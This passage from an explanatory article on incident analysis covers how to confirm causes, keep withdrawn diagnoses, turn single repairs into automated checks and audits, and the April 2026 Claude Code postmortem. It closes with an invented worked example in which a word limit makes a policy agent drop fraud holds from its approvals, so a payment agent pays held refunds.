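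"Coordination failure" has a similar weakness. It means the trouble arose between agents, but an engineer can't fix anything until the report identifies the message, the missing information and the check that should have caught the loss. Both labels work for grouping incidents if the report also includes these details.

### Confirming the cause

An explanation can fit the logs and still be wrong. Shaikh and colleagues call a diagnosis confirmed only if they removed the fix and the failure came back. They did this for most of their 147 incidents.

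Two tests of the repaired stall detector each removed one rule. Without the new rule, the detector again stopped an improving repair in its third round, and removing a related rule let a stuck repair run without ever being stopped. A detector that never stopped anything could have passed a test that only checked for stopping too early.

This test shows that a condition made a difference in the system as it was, but other conditions may also have been necessary. Like a replay, the test needs harmless copies of the tools and repeated runs.

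A correct prediction can further confirm a diagnosis. In one incident, Shaikh and colleagues used their diagnosis to predict the value a failing test would give on its next run, and that value then appeared three times. Stating a prediction in advance prevents an investigator from adjusting the explanation to fit the result.

The team also keeps its wrong diagnoses and marks them as withdrawn. In one, it blamed a component for publishing events twice, but measurements showed that the component worked correctly. In another, it suspected that the platform had no way to retry a task, but a retry mechanism existed and had run twice during the incident. Shaikh and colleagues consider a collection of diagnoses untrustworthy if none are marked as withdrawn. Keeping withdrawn diagnoses also saves later investigators from repeating the work.

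Wu went through six wrong explanations for a 60-day backup failure, including a faulty disk format and a disconnected drive. Some files did have the wrong owner, but the backups kept failing after Wu fixed this. After each wrong explanation, Wu added a new measurement instead of changing code on a guess. The operating system's log finally showed that the system was denying access.

These practices reduce the risk of error, but Wu and Shaikh and colleagues were still investigating their own systems. Shaikh and colleagues chose not to publish the share of incidents due to each type of cause, because they would have had to assign the categories themselves long after the incidents.

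### From one repair to an automatic check

A lesson can be forgotten even when the diagnosis was correct. Wu describes three stages in making a correction last:

1. The engineer repairs the fault.
2. The engineer writes a general rule that covers similar faults.
3. A program checks the whole system for violations of the rule.

Wu repaired a script that used a software module without loading it. Two days later, an automatic editing tool introduced the same mistake into eight other scripts. Each had a safeguard that let the job continue after an error, so all eight skipped a new validation step and still passed their tests. Wu's repair had corrected only one script and added nothing to prevent the tool from making the same mistake in others.

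By the end of the study, the system had 23 general rules and 14 programs that checked for violations. Wu found that no fault covered by one of these programs recurred, and that every fault that did recur had received only a single repair. The study lasted eight weeks, so some of the programs had been running for only a short time.

Wu also reviewed 15 of the incidents to see what the system's automated audit could have done.

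| Question | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Could the audit have fully caught the failure beforehand? | 0 of 15 |
| Could it have given a partial warning? | 2 of 15 |
| Did it miss the failure because nobody had thought to check that aspect of the system? | 12 of 15 |
| Do the checks added afterwards at least half cover the same kind of failure? | 13 of 15 |

Wu concludes that an audit is good at preventing repeats but poor at predicting new failures. The zero partly reflects how incidents were selected, because the study included only those that had got past every automated check. The 13 is Wu's judgement of what the new checks would block, not a count of failures they have stopped. Wu tested some of the new checks in a separate exercise by deliberately introducing 16 faults, ten of them copied from past incidents. The checks detected all 16, but only after Wu had added more checks in response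 to the first attempt.

A check also has to be able to fail. Wu deliberately broke something that a new check was supposed to detect, saw that the check still passed, and so discovered the 67 checks that had been running as empty programs. Wu now relies on a new check only after it has detected a deliberate fault. Shaikh and colleagues follow the same rule and deleted two checks that no deliberate fault could trigger.

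Each new safeguard is another part that can fail. A program that Wu added to keep the job schedule correct caused three incidents. A fix to a function that retries commands made 20 scripts stop partway without an error message. Wu now tries to remove an equivalent mechanism before adding a new one.

Anthropic's corrections after the Claude Code incidents focus on catching faults before a release reaches everyone. The instruction limiting message length had passed several weeks of internal tests. Anthropic found the 3% drop only later, when it removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations.

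In its April 2026 postmortem, Anthropic said it planned to run broad evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and to continue testing the effect of individual lines. It also planned a waiting period and a gradual rollout for any change that might reduce the model's intelligence. More of its staff would use the same version as the public. The postmortem includes no results for these measures.

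### A worked analysis: refunds on held orders

Suppose the refund service from the first section now has to handle fraud holds. When the fraud team suspects a false claim, it puts a hold on the order, and look_up_order returns the hold with the order record. The policy agent may still approve the claim, but it has to tell the payment agent not to pay until the fraud team releases the order. The events and figures in this example are invented.

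**Summary.** Between 1 and 3 December, the service paid 40 refunds, totaling $3,120, on orders under a fraud hold. The failure went undetected for 55 hours and 43 minutes, until a fraud analyst noticed it by chance. No automatic alarm went off.

| Time | Event | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 24 November, 10:00 | A developer adds "Reply in at most 20 words" to the policy agent's instructions so that staff can read approvals more quickly | Change log |
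| 1 December, 08:30 | The fraud team puts 60 orders on hold | Order database |
| 1 December, 09:12 | The payment agent refunds the first held order | Payment log |
| 3 December, 16:40 | The payment agent refunds the fortieth | Payment log |
| 3 December, 16:55 | An analyst opens a held order and finds a completed refund | Analyst's message |
| 3 December, 17:10 | The on-call engineer stops the payment agent | Orchestrator log |

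Customers made claims on 46 of the 60 held orders, and the intake agent included the hold in all 46 case notes. One note reads: "Order 50117, one lamp, $40, reported broken. Fraud hold: no payment until the fraud team releases the order." The policy agent's approval reads: "Approved: refund $40 on order 50117 for a damaged lamp. Pay to the original card." The approval is 15 words long, and a sentence about the hold would have taken it over the limit.

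The policy agent omitted the hold from 40 of its 46 approvals, and the payment agent paid all 40. When the policy agent mentioned the hold in the other six, the payment agent waited. The hold was therefore lost at the second handoff, between the policy agent and the payment agent.

**Why it happened now**

The failure required both the word limit and a claim on a held order, which first occurred together on 1 December. Before 24 November, when approvals were longer, the service had handled nine claims on held orders correctly. No such claims arrived between 24 and 30 November.

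**Withdrawn diagnosis.** The engineer first suspected that the holds had appeared in the order database too late, but withdrew this explanation because the recorded tool results include the hold in all 46 cases. The explanation remains in the report with the evidence against it.

**Layers.** The trigger was the 20-word limit. The amplifier was the payment tool, which never checked for a hold. Only a sentence in another agent's message restricted payment, so any omission of that sentence could lead to a payment. The concealer was a daily check that compared refunds with approvals. These matched in all 40 cases, so the check reported no problems.

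To test the cause, the engineer picks ten of the 46 case notes at random and runs the policy and payment agents five times on each, using a test copy of the payment tool. In live use, the agent omitted the hold in 40 of 46 approvals, so the engineer predicts about 43 omissions in 50 runs with the word limit in place.

| Version | Approvals without the hold | Refunds paid |
|---|---|---|
| Word limit in place, as on 1 December | 42 of 50 | 42 |
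| Word limit removed | 2 of 50 | 2 |
| Word limit in place, hold added to each approval that lacks it | 0 of 50 | 0 |
| Word limit in place, payment tool refuses held orders | 43 of 50 | 0 |

The result with the word limit is close to the prediction, and removing the limit prevents nearly all the omissions. Adding the missing sentence alone stops the payments, which confirms that the payment agent obeys a hold when it receives one.

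Removing the word limit is not enough, because at a rate of 2 in 50, another 46 claims would still lead to about two forbidden refunds. Having the payment tool refuse these refunds prevents them regardless of how the policy agent words its approval.

The report names three conditions that led to the incident: a word limit that left no room to mention the hold, a payment tool that did not check for holds, and an alarm that compared refunds only with approvals. The label "model error" would direct attention to the policy agent, which left out the hold but was following an instruction to be brief. "Coordination failure" is accurate but doesn't suggest a repair.

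**Corrections.**

- The developer removes the word limit, and the fraud team tries to recover the money.
- The payment tool reads the hold from the order database and refuses to pay. It returns "refused: fraud hold" so that the agent doesn't mistake the refusal for a temporary fault and try again.
- A daily program compares refunds with holds and alerts the fraud team directly.
- The team adopts a general rule that the tool that makes a payment must enforce every restriction on that payment. Before each release, an automatic test places every type of restriction on a test order and confirms that the tool refuses it.
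- The engineer switches off the new refusal in a test copy, pays a held order and confirms that the daily program raises an alarm.
- Every change to an agent's instructions has to pass an evaluation that includes held orders.

A gradual rollout alone would not have caught this fault. No claims on held orders arrived in the first week after the change, so a week's trial on some customers would have found nothing wrong. The evaluation has to include the rare case deliberately.

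**Remaining doubt.** The 50 runs in each test use only ten case notes, so they are weaker evidence than 50 separate claims. The model runs on a provider's servers and may have changed since 1 December. Nobody knows why the policy agent omitted the hold twice even without the word limit.

The size of the loss is uncertain too, because some of the 40 customers may have had honest claims. The word limit may also have removed other details since 24 November, such as requests for store credit. The report stays open until the engineer has checked the approvals for orders without a hold.
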